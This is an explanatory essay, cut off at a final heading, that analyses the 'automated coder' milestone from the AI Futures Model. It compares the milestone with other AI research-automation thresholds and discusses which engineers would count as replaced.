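# The automated coder threshold: testing whether AI could replace an AI company's engineers

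## An AI company's coding work and the automated coder milestone

The automated coder is a milestone that forecasters use to track how close artificial intelligence (AI) has come to doing AI research by itself. An AI system reaches it when, working alone, it could do a leading AI company's coding as productively as the company's human coders could without AI. The milestone comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of when AI systems will take over AI research and how quickly they will improve afterwards. It was published by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The milestone's importance depends on how much of a company's progress comes from coding.

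### From an idea to a better model

A frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable models, improves its models mainly by running experiments. Somebody thinks of a change to the training data or method and tries it on a small model. If the change helps, the company tries it on larger models, and changes that still help go into the big training run that produces a model for release.

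That last run uses only a small share of the company's computing power, or compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other exploratory work. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found that final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of this spending. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but at all three, most of the money went to experiments and other work outside the final runs.

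AI companies divide their research work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes research scientists as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which projects get the chips. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs, improve efficiency and build datasets.

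Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics better if the hard problems came late in its training instead of being mixed in throughout. She spends a day deciding the idea is worth testing, choosing a model small enough to be cheap to train, and planning four training runs, two in the new order and two in the old, so that she can tell a real difference from luck. An engineer then spends five days writing a program that sorts the problems by difficulty, changing the code that feeds data to the model, and finding a bug that would have spoiled the comparison. The runs take four days on a few hundred chips. The new order does slightly better, and the researcher has to judge whether the gain would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

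Her part of the work draws on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The engineer's five days are coding, and the four days on the chips are experiment compute. If an AI system did the coding in half a day, the experiment would take five and a half days instead of ten, so coding ten times faster would not quite double the pace. Even instant coding would only cut the total to five days. The engineer could use the time saved to prepare other experiments, but those need chips too, and someone has to think of experiments worth running.

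The AI Futures model has the same division in its equations. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and the model multiplies that number by research taste to get total research effort. Better taste therefore raises the value of every experiment, while more coding labour helps less and less if the supply of chips stays fixed.

Coding and taste are harder to separate than the equations suggest. Toner and colleagues cite a small interview-style study that sorted AI research into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They class analysing results as engineer-style work, whereas the AI Futures Project counts learning from experiments as taste. The researcher's final judgement in the mathematics example could therefore count as either, depending on the scheme.

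Some forecasters do not separate coding from research taste. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, treats AI research as one pool of tasks and tracks the fraction that AI can do. The reason given is that taste, at least in its early forms, overlaps with the planning that any coding project requires. This has some merit, because an AI system that can plan a month of programming must be able to decide what is worth building. But the model cannot represent a later period in which coding is already automated and better taste keeps speeding up research. Forecasting that period requires treating the two skills separately and having a name for the point at which coding becomes automated.

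### Uplift, time horizon and effective compute

Forecasters describe progress towards the automated coder milestone with a few measures. One is coding uplift, which is coding productivity with AI divided by coding productivity without it, so an uplift of 2x means that engineers are twice as productive at coding. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, defines it as the speedup per hour of coding and distinguishes it from the increase in a researcher's total output and from the overall speedup of research and development, which depends on compute as well as people.

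These quantities differ widely. Kwa assumes that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. In his simplest model, a standard production function from economics, a researcher's overall gain is the square root of the coding uplift if AI helps with nothing else, so coding four times as fast makes a researcher twice as productive. He also cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, in which overall progress scales with that gain raised to the power 0.55 when compute stays the same. By that formula, the 4x coding uplift makes the company's research about 1.5 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but they show why a claim of "4x" is hard to interpret without knowing what became four times faster.

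A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In practice, according to the AI Futures Project, you would do better to use the model for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a human for much longer ones.

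Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which gives forecasters a single scale for AI capability. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computing power, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. But judging whether two models are equally capable requires some test of capability. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project switched its website in August 2026 to show the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By then, the project's forecasters also doubted that a single quantity of training compute still determines what a model can do.

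### The definition and its short versions

A footnote to the December 2025 post gives the full definition of the automated coder. The AI Futures Project imagines an AI system "dropped into present day" at a company trying to build artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do almost everything. The company removes all its human coders and may use 5% of its compute to run the system. The system qualifies if it is as productive on its own as "only human coders with no AIs".

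The test compares two imaginary companies. In the human-only company, engineers write all the code without AI assistance. In the AI-only company, the AI system does all the coding and there are no engineers. If the human-only company would need twelve months to develop a certain improved model, the AI-only company must develop it in twelve months or less. The present-day condition is meant to keep everything else about the two companies the same. A system that arrives in 2029 is tested with the staff, code and chips of today's company, so other improvements made by then don't count in its favor.

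People discussing the milestone rarely repeat all of this. One short version, from the main text of the December post, is an AI that can fully automate the company's coding work, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the other, defining the milestone as the point at which a company would sooner "lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI to write software. The group's August 2026 update uses nearly the same wording, with "fire" for "lay off", and adds that you would rather hire only AIs than only humans.

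The layoff version is closer to the footnote. It describes a company forced to give up either its engineers or its AI, and a company that cares only about speed would keep whichever is faster alone. The footnote makes the same comparison but adds the 5% limit and the present-day condition. The "entire coding staff" version is easier to misread because it suggests that the engineers would have nothing left to add. The footnote requires only that AI without engineers keep up with engineers without AI, and a company free to keep both may well want both.

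Full replacement is the right picture in one respect, though, because with no human coders, any coding task the AI system cannot do stays undone. If the system wrote excellent code but could not work out why a training run had stalled, the AI-only company would be stuck, however fast the system was at other tasks. The AI Futures Project therefore places the milestone at the level where AIs alone can do the full range of coding tasks.

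Whether any system will reach that level is a modelling assumption. In the AI Futures model, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so AI can do every task at some finite level of capability. The METR note calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, and in its own model the automated share of AI research approaches 100% without ever reaching it. The AI Futures Project replies that a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean humans always remain better at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. That seems right in the long run, and METR chose its assumption to be conservative, not because of evidence that such tasks exist. But the argument does little to settle how long automating the last few per cent will take, which the date of the milestone depends on.

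### The milestone's place in the model

The AI Futures Project's model divides the future of AI research into stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends when an automated coder arrives. In the next, AI automates research taste. That stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", an automated coder that also matches the taste of the best human researcher and so makes human researchers obsolete. After that, the model covers AI systems improving themselves, possibly as far as superintelligence. It uses the same equations throughout, and the milestones mark where different parts of them begin to dominate.

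Until the automated coder arrives, the December model relies mainly on the growth of METR's time horizons for coding, which can be measured now. After that, the time horizon doesn't directly affect the results. Further gains in coding also matter less and less, because the company runs short of compute for its experiments. In the mathematics example, instant coding still left four days of waiting for the chips. The pace of progress then depends on how much automated coding has already sped up research, how good the AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. There is much less data on these three factors than on time horizons.

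The milestone lets forecasters estimate when AI will finish taking over coding separately from how fast things will move afterwards, and they can be fairly confident about one and quite unsure about the other. It also gives them an endpoint when they extrapolate a trend in AI coding ability. The AI Futures Project's earlier headline milestone, the superhuman coder, served the same purpose but required far more speed and efficiency. The automated coder should also arrive sooner. In the group's update for early 2026, two of its forecasters gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for it.

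With dates that close, the loose ends in the wording matter. They concern the comparison, the people and the compute.

Engineers at frontier companies use AI heavily, so nobody can directly measure how fast a human-only company would work. Its speed has to be estimated from how much the engineers would slow down without their AI tools, so people who disagree about today's coding uplift will also disagree about how high the threshold is.

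The "human coders" to be removed are hard to separate from other staff at an AI company, because scientists' and engineers' tasks overlap. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau has asked who exactly would be removed. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, as Kwa assumes, it is unclear whether they would be removed with the coders, stay, or stay but not be allowed to code.

The size of the 5% compute allowance depends on which year counts as the present day, because compute budgets are growing very quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Five per cent of the 2026 figure is about $2.5 billion, compared with about $800 million for 2025. The allowance covers running the AI system, but not the experiments it writes code for. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a similar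 split for a leading company with automated research, with 5–10% of compute for running the AIs and 35% for their experiments.

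## What the productivity test compares, and how other thresholds differ

Let H be a company's human coders, A the AI system, and f(H, A) the speed at which the company makes progress with both. This combined company is the one that actually exists. The human-only company has no AI system and progresses at speed f(H, 0), while the AI-only company has no human coders and progresses at speed f(0, A). All three have the same researchers and managers, and the same chips for experiments.

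With A limited to 5% of the company's compute, the system is an automated coder if

f(0, A) ≥ f(H, 0).

The combined company's speed appears nowhere in this inequality, although it is the only one of the three speeds that anyone can observe.

### Equivalence and redundancy

The AI Futures Project's layoff wording leads to the same inequality by way of money. Suppose a company must either fire its engineers or stop using AI for software, and let v be what each unit of speed is worth to it. Firing the engineers is the better choice when

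v × f(0, A) − cost of the AI − cost of the layoffs ≥ v × f(H, 0) − wages − cost of giving up AI.

Set the four costs aside and v cancels, which leaves f(0, A) ≥ f(H, 0).

A real company's choice between engineers and AI could depend on cost, so any layoffs will be poor evidence of whether AI has reached the milestone. If the engineers cost $1 billion a year and the AI system cost $2.5 billion (about 5% of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026), a company that watched its spending would keep the engineers until the AI's extra speed was worth another $1.5 billion a year. If AI were cheap enough, the same company might fire its engineers while the AI was still slower than they were.

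In the layoff wordings that the AI Futures Project used in early 2026 and in its August update, the human-only company gives up AI only for coding. Researchers at both the human-only and AI-only companies could still ask a chatbot to suggest experiments. The December footnote uses only the phrase "no AIs", which might cover every use. The narrower reading makes more sense for a coding milestone, because otherwise the human-only company would also lose help with research ideas, and the comparison would no longer be about coding.

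The description of an AI that replaces the "entire coding staff" suggests something much stronger:

f(0, A) ≥ f(H, A).

This condition is redundancy, meaning that a company that already has the AI system gains nothing by having engineers too. The automated coder test requires only equivalence, f(0, A) ≥ f(H, 0), which does not imply redundancy. Redundancy does imply equivalence, because a company with both can always leave the AI switched off, so f(H, A) is at least as large as f(H, 0).

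Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, draws the same distinction with examples from outside AI on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In chess, she writes, computers alone would now win more games per dollar than teams of humans and computers, which makes the human slightly worse than redundant. Farming is at the other extreme. She estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. Without people, yields would fall by 100%, because tractors can't plan a season or drive themselves to the field. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines need each other.

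In the notation, farm machinery makes f(H, A) more than ten times f(H, 0), while f(0, A) is still zero. So even a very large uplift does not show that AI has passed the test. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August update made this objection to its use of coding uplift in forecasting. The commenter argued that however much AI multiplies what engineers do, the product is zero without engineers, so the forecasters need evidence that the AI can work independently. The logic is right, but the AI Futures Project assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, which makes a large uplift a sign that few tasks remain. If AI could not automate some tasks, coding could become ten times faster while the AI-only company still could not finish a model.

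Another commenter, replying to the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update, called the layoff wording ambiguous. The commenter said that no company faces such a choice, and that a company that made it would probably fall behind its rivals whichever way it chose. The commenter also found it unclear where the milestone falls on a range from a catastrophic layoff, through one that would be a serious but manageable setback, to one that has already happened because the engineers were no longer worth their pay. One of the forecasters conceded the weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

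The notation removes part of the ambiguity. The commenter's range describes how much speed a company would lose by firing its engineers, which is the gap between f(H, A) and f(0, A). The milestone does not require that gap to be any particular size. A company could have an automated coder even if firing its engineers would be catastrophic, as long as losing the AI would be at least as bad. The other complaint is still valid, because nobody can run the experiment.

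A third commenter proposed watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on engineers' salaries. That would be observable, but it measures what the company will pay for a little more of each while it has both. Spending could therefore reach this threshold before AI can replace the engineers, just as a farm can spend more on machinery than on wages even though it still needs workers to run the machines.

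### What the comparison leaves open

Suppose the company switched off its coding agents. After a year or more of supervising AI, its engineers would be out of practice at writing code, and they would be working in a codebase they had not written and might not understand. They would be slow at first and get faster over the following months. If they worked at 60% of their old speed in the early months and regained all of it within a year, an AI system that worked at 80% of their old speed would pass a test held in the first month and fail one held a year later.

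The December footnote describes a company with "only human coders", which seems to mean engineers who are used to working without AI, while the layoff wording describes a company that stops using AI, which seems to mean engineers who have just lost their tools. Giving the engineers time to readjust is the better choice. Otherwise, f(H, 0) would fall as engineers became more dependent on their tools, and the threshold would get easier to pass each year for reasons unrelated to what AI can do alone.

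The AI-only company also needs time to adjust, and perhaps permission to reorganise. Engineering departments divide work into pieces that suit people, and much of what engineers know about a project isn't written down. An AI system placed in that arrangement overnight would do worse than the same system in a company organised around it.

How much worse depends on what kind of work the AI is good at. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes running AI agents, almost without supervision, on software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They did well because the results were easy to check, so an agent could write tests and keep improving its program against them. On a difficult AI research task, where the choice of ideas mattered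 more, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt thinks that little of the present work at AI companies is as easy to check as these software projects. A company free to reorganise could probably make more of its work easy to check, which would raise f(0, A) with no change in the AI.

The AI Futures Project explicitly allows preparation time in some of its later milestones. Its definition of AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work depends partly on what the system could automate with a large technology company's resources and "three months to prep". The definition of the automated coder has no such allowance. Giving both imaginary companies a few months to prepare would be fair, and would keep the result from depending on how disruptive the first week was.

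The definition also has no separate standard for code quality. It hardly needs one, because messy code eventually slows a project down, but the slowdown only counts if it falls within the period over which speed is measured. Greenblatt's agents produced low-quality code, with bugs and missing features, although he thinks methods he developed afterwards would have made most of it acceptable. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models he used, often skipped large parts of a task, which he had to correct with better instructions and software around the model. Cotra, writing in 2026, expected that teams of agents left to do AI research without people would probably get "catastrophically stuck", and that progress would stop within weeks. An AI-only company like this might look fast in its first month but have a speed of zero over a year. The twelve months it takes to develop an improved model, in the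 earlier example, would be long enough to catch most such failures, but a month would be too short.

The comparison should include maintenance for the same reason. A company's engineers spend part of their time keeping old systems running. If an AI wrote new experiment code quickly but let the training infrastructure decay, the company's work would slow down the following year.

### Which day is the present day?

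The result of the test also depends on whether the company in it grows, as AI companies quickly do. If it does, an AI system could fail the test one year and pass it the next without improving. For example, a company might have 1,000 engineers and be able to run 2,000 copies of an AI system on 5% of its compute. A year later it has 1,500 engineers and three times the compute, so the same 5% share runs 6,000 copies. The number of copies per engineer has risen from two to four. If copies work together as well as people do, each one now needs to be only a quarter as productive as an engineer for the system to match the staff, rather than half as productive.

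Growth can also make the threshold harder to meet. A company training on more chips has harder engineering problems and more code to maintain, so a system that could have kept it running last year may not be able to this year.

The phrase "dropped into present day" prevents both kinds of drift by keeping the company fixed. The milestone then depends only on the AI system, as forecasters need when they extrapolate a trend in ability.

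Fixing the company at the present day makes the comparison more hypothetical as time passes. If a system arrives in 2029, its developers will have designed it for the chips and software of 2029, and someone will have to estimate how it would have run on a few billion dollars' worth of older hardware. By then few people will remember what the older company's engineers worked on. The layoff wording, by contrast, naturally refers to a company with whatever compute and staff it has when the choice comes up. The two versions of the definition agree now but will diverge as companies grow. The date of the present day is also unclear. The AI Futures Project published the phrase in December 2025, but someone reading it in 2028 could reasonably take it to mean 2028, an ambiguity that naming a year would remove.

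### Speed as the measure of output

All of these comparisons measure output by how fast the company progresses rather than by how much code it produces, because the amount of code has no fixed relation to how much the company gets done. Counting code would be simpler, though, and AI companies publish figures for the share of their code that AI writes.

Kwa gives several reasons why such counts may exaggerate. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as a person's code for the same job. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. If code is worth a tenth as much, producing twenty times as much of it only doubles the total value. Kwa adds that some of it might be worth nothing to the research and exist only because programming with AI is fun.

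In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Greenblatt makes a similar point about the share of lines written by AI. He estimated that AI was then probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet the company's employees reported that it sped them up by only 20–40%. Even if AI wrote all the code, productivity could still vary widely, because an engineer may spend as long directing and correcting an AI as she once spent typing.

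For the automated coder, it makes no difference whether f is the speed of the whole project or the productivity of coding alone, because if the two companies are otherwise equal, the one that gets more useful coding done is at least as fast. The choice matters once a milestone includes a percentage. Progress also depends on chips and research taste, so a large loss of coding productivity causes a smaller loss of speed. By Kwa's rough formulas, a company could lose almost two thirds of its coding productivity and slow down by only 25%. A threshold of "25% less" would therefore mean quite different things for speed and for coding productivity.

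### Other thresholds in the same notation

Before the AI Futures Project adopted the automated coder, its headline milestone was the superhuman coder, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined in *Timelines Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario. A company has a superhuman coder if 5% of its compute is enough to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The speed refers to finished tasks, so an agent that wrote code 100 times as fast as a person but needed ten attempts would not qualify. The system must also handle coding tasks from any researcher's specialty. It does not need research taste, although Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first one to have at least as much as a median researcher at a frontier company.

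In December 2025 the AI Futures Project restated this as a comparison between companies. The AI must be at least as productive as a coding staff in which every engineer is as good as the best one, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies. If S is that imaginary staff, the condition is f(0, A) ≥ f(S, 0).

The superhuman AI researcher must satisfy the automated coder's inequality and, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a human research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best member. This share is smaller than the 5% allowed for coding because people at AI companies spend less labour choosing experiments than writing code.

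Cotra and Greenblatt set their milestones for AI research as a whole, so their versions of the test remove researchers as well as coders. In a definition she quotes on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She describes the 25% figure as "pretty arbitrary". Her weaker milestone, parity, is the first point at which losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people.

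Greenblatt adopted the idea of parity and made it more specific. In the Redwood Research post, he says the leading AI company reaches parity when it would do better to fire all the humans working on AI research than to go back to "2020-era AI". He includes everyone who can program or has done machine learning research. This group is wider than Cotra's technical staff and might include many managers.

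AI companies also use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Kwa notes that extra chips do not count towards the doubling. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "high" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached the "critical" level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Later revisions may word these levels differently.

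| Threshold | Who leaves the company | Condition | Compute for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Coders | f(0, A) ≥ f(H, 0) | 5% |
| Superhuman coder | Coders | f(0, A) ≥ f(S, 0), where S is 30 times as many engineers, all as good as the best and 30 times as fast | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Coders and researchers | f(0, A) ≥ f(H, 0), plus the taste of a staff made up of top researchers | 5% for coding, 1% for taste |
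| Cotra's full automation | All technical staff | g(0, A) > 0.75 × g(T, A) | No stated limit |
| Greenblatt's parity | Everyone who can program or has done machine learning research | g(0, A) ≥ g(T, 2020-era AI) | No stated limit |
| Anthropic's threshold | Nobody | g(T, A) ≥ 2 × g(T, 0), sustained | No stated limit |
| OpenAI's "critical" level (April 2025) | Nobody | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | No stated limit |

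### Which thresholds are stricter

The superhuman coder is stricter than the automated coder, because a staff like S would outperform any real staff. Thirty copies of each engineer, working 30 times as fast, would supply 900 times the labour, before counting the improvement from average engineers to the best one. The usefulness of that labour would grow by less than 900 times, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The AI Futures Project estimates that multiplying the number of engineers speeds up their work by roughly the square root of that multiple. Thirty copies of each engineer would then give a speedup of about 5.5 times, and with the thirtyfold speed, S would be equivalent to the ordinary staff working about 160 times as fast. The company would gain far less, because its experiments would still have to wait for chips.

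A superhuman AI researcher is an automated coder by definition, so that milestone is also stricter than the automated coder. But being a superhuman researcher doesn't imply being a superhuman coder, or vice versa. A system with excellent research taste that only just matched the engineers at coding would be a superhuman researcher but not a superhuman coder. Mediocre taste would keep a system from being a superhuman researcher, even if it had 30 times the agents and speed and so qualified as a superhuman coder.

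Parity across AI research is harder to reach than the automated coder threshold if both tests give the AI the same compute and use the same year's company. A company that replaces only its coders with AI is at least as fast as one that replaces everybody, so f(0, A) ≥ g(0, A). At parity, g(0, A) is at least the speed of the full staff with 2020-era AI. That speed is close to f(H, 0) because coding tools in 2020 were very limited, so a system that reaches parity should also pass the coding test.

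One of Greenblatt's readers noticed that he gave the automated coder a higher probability than parity in every year, and wondered whether the order should be reversed. It should not, because the automated coder has to replace only the coders and can rely on human researchers to tell it what to build. The compute limit complicates this, though. A system that needed 30% of the company's chips to do the staff's work might reach parity and still fail as an automated coder.

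Cotra compares the company without its staff to the company with both staff and AI, so her milestone is closer to redundancy than to equivalence. She describes it as somewhat beyond parity. Whether it is depends on how much AI helps the combined company. If firing everyone leaves more than 75% of the combined company's speed, this is at least what the staff could do without AI as long as

0.75 × g(T, A) ≥ g(T, 0),

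which means that the AI makes the combined company at least a third faster. An AI system able to run most of a frontier company's research by itself would surely do that, so in practice Cotra's milestone implies parity, and through parity the automated coder, again with the compute limit aside. In principle, a weak AI might add so little to a staff that the condition failed, but such an AI would have no chance of keeping three quarters of the company's speed alone.

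The test allows a 25% slowdown, which corresponds to losing about 40% of a company's effective research labour if progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55. Greenblatt reserves "full automation" for a slowdown of only around 5%, or about 9% of the labour by the same formula. But in early 2026 he gave parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and full automation perhaps 26%, which suggests that he expected AI to progress quickly from one to the other.

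Meeting Anthropic's threshold does not imply meeting the automated coder threshold, or the reverse, because Anthropic's concerns a company that keeps its staff. AI could double the pace of progress and still be useless without people, as farm machinery is. AI could also match the engineers without doubling the pace of progress. If an AI system exactly equaled their coding productivity, the company would have twice as much with both as with either alone, but by Kwa's formulas it would progress only about 1.2 times as fast, well below the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

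Which threshold is likely to come first depends on how much uplift each one involves. Kwa guesses that progress will double when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. If AI helped only with coding, his square-root rule would put coding uplift at about 12x by then. In the August update, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project associates the automated coder with a coding uplift of about 20x. On those numbers, Anthropic would cross its threshold a little before the automated coder arrived, and sooner still if AI also helped choose experiments. But both uplift figures are guesses, and the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

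OpenAI's "high" level looks considerably easier to reach than the automated coder, because an AI could be a capable assistant to each researcher without being able to run a company's engineering alone. The "critical" level is harder to compare. A superhuman research scientist could presumably write its own code, but much of a fivefold speedup since 2024 might come from chips OpenAI has bought since then. Unlike Anthropic's doubling, the April 2025 wording doesn't correct for them.

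### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

The AI Futures Project has published very little about why it changed its headline milestone. A footnote to the December 2025 post records the change and adds that the automated coder "has a weaker efficiency requirement". The structure of the model suggests a reason. The boundary between its coding stage and its research-taste stage should fall where AI coders become as good as human ones. The superhuman coder milestone puts the boundary later, after the AI has also become far more numerous and far faster, and the number 30 in its definition has no special significance.

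The group changed its definition of the superhuman AI researcher in the same way. The old definition required the AI to match the company's best researchers at 30 times their speed and 30 times their number, while the new one only requires it to match them. Dropping the multipliers makes sense in a model where a shortage of chips holds up experiments, because speeding up an already very fast coding staff adds little. It also separates whether AI can do the work from how cheaply it can do it.

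The two coding milestones may be closer in calendar time than a factor of 900 suggests. One method in *Timelines Forecast* had a separate step for cost and speed. It began with AI that could do the work of a frontier company's engineers at human cost and speed, and ended with 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's median estimate for this step was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6 months, while two professional forecasters working with them put it at 13.5 months. Their ranges were wide, and Lifland's ran from one month to four years. The medians fit with the August 2026 description of the superhuman coder as only "somewhat stronger" than its replacement.

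Still, the old and new forecasts can't be compared by year alone, because the automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. In early 2026, their medians for the automated coder were mid-2030 and mid-2028. Since the years were about the same for an easier milestone, both probably expected the superhuman coder later than they had before. The December post avoids this problem by running the old and new models to the same milestone, the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median estimates, the old model put it in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031.

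## Which people count as the engineers to be removed

In a spring 2026 post, Jacob Pfau called the instruction to "remove all human coders" ambiguous and proposed removing everyone "best described as individual contributors" to the company's engineering. An individual contributor does technical work directly and does not mainly manage other people, so this reading removes the engineers but keeps research scientists and managers.

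The first version of the post quoted a different phrase as the ambiguous one. A reader replied that, unless they had badly misunderstood Daniel Kokotajlo, that phrase meant a company that used no AI assistants for coding. Pfau agreed and corrected the post. Neither of them speaks for the AI Futures Project, but their reading of the human-only company fits the project's wording. The AI-only company is harder to define because the people who stay there may also know how to code.

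### Three ways to remove the coders

Pfau's rule removes people according to their job. A second rule could ban the task of coding, so that nobody writes code, whatever their title, but everyone stays at the company. A third could remove the hours that all staff spend coding, leaving them only the rest of their working week.

A hypothetical AI company has 100 staff: 50 engineers, 30 researchers, 10 managers and 10 infrastructure and security staff. The engineers spend all their time coding, which here includes fixing bugs and watching training runs. The researchers code for half their time. If the infrastructure and security staff do too, and the managers don't code, the company has 70 full-time equivalents (FTE) of coding: 50 from engineers, 15 from researchers and 5 from infrastructure and security. Its other work takes 30 FTE.

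| Rule | People who leave | Coding withdrawn, out of 70 FTE | Staff time left | Who can instruct the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By job | 50 engineers, perhaps also the 10 infrastructure and security staff | 50 or 55 FTE | 50 or 40 FTE | Researchers, managers, and infrastructure staff if they stay |
| By task | Nobody | 70 FTE | 100 FTE | Everyone, including the 50 engineers |
| By hours | 50 engineers, while 40 other people go half-time | 70 FTE | 30 FTE | Researchers, managers and infrastructure staff, in the time they have left |

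The job rule leaves 15 to 20 FTE of human coding in a company that is supposed to have none. An AI system could fail at the hardest fifth of the work and still pass, because the researchers would do that part themselves. Forbidding the researchers to code would prevent this, but it would free 15 FTE of their time to direct the AI.

The task rule is much too weak. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report on how the company uses its Claude models, one employee said they had last written code about five months earlier. If every engineer worked like that, the company would satisfy the task rule without losing any engineers.

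The hours rule fits the purpose of the test best, because it removes exactly the labour the AI is supposed to replace. It also suits the AI Futures model, which treats human coding as an amount of labour rather than a list of employees. But someone has to estimate the hours, and few companies would know how much time their researchers spent coding before AI. The "half" in this example is only a round number.

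### Titles, managers and night shifts

Job titles are a poor guide to who would leave under Pfau's rule. According to Anthropic's *Join the team*, a careers page from 2025, research and engineering hires all had the title "Member of Technical Staff", and the boundary between the two kinds of work had dissolved. A later version of the page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, omits the shared title but still includes the statement that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. Anthropic (2026), a guide to moving large codebases between programming languages, still uses the title for one of the company's engineers. A single Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, covers both roles, and the duties include making the computing cluster more reliable, which is infrastructure work.

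If a company's technical staff share a title, removing people by title would remove either nearly all of them or none. Pfau's phrase "best described as" avoids this problem because it depends on what each person does. It may work better than the shared title suggests, because the 2025 page also describes applicants as falling into two distinct groups by experience, and most of the staff could probably be sorted the same way. But this evidence comes from one company and covers only people's backgrounds when they applied. Their daily work may have changed a good deal since.

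Researchers who instruct the AI may also be doing engineering. A researcher who asks for an experiment is doing research, but if she also specifies which files to change and in what order, and then checks the result line by line, she is doing much of an engineer's job in English. Anthropic describes a progression among its own staff in which new employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, while more experienced ones receive a goal and work out the method. An automated coder should be like the experienced engineer, with people supplying the goal and judging the result.

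In April 2026 Anthropic published a research experiment that tried something close to this, with the right division of labour for the test. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far the weak supervisor could bring the strong model towards the performance it would reach if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and a problem with a numerical score is easier to hand over than most engineering.

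Managers can also go back to engineering. Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, used hundreds of agents to convert a Python codebase into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He ran the whole conversion three times, revising its rules after each attempt and discarding the first two results. Pfau's rule would probably keep Krieger because he is best described as a manager, so the company would still have a very good engineer after its engineers were removed. The hours rule would count his weekend as coding.

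The AI-only company would also need a way to respond when a training run crashes at night. In one example from Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs started to crash after a routine upgrade. The engineer gave Claude some text about the problem, access to the cluster, and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. An automatic alert could have supplied what the engineer did. Incidents the AI cannot solve are a bigger worry. Anthropic reports that 76% of Claude's sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026 succeeded without correction, as judged by another copy of Claude. In the rest, Claude either did not clearly succeed or needed correcting, and the AI-only company would have no engineers to take over.

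The test should withdraw human diagnosis and repair of software, but keep the people who replace broken hardware and control access to systems. This means splitting the infrastructure and security team, which is possible under the hours rule but not the job rule.

### Charging for supervision

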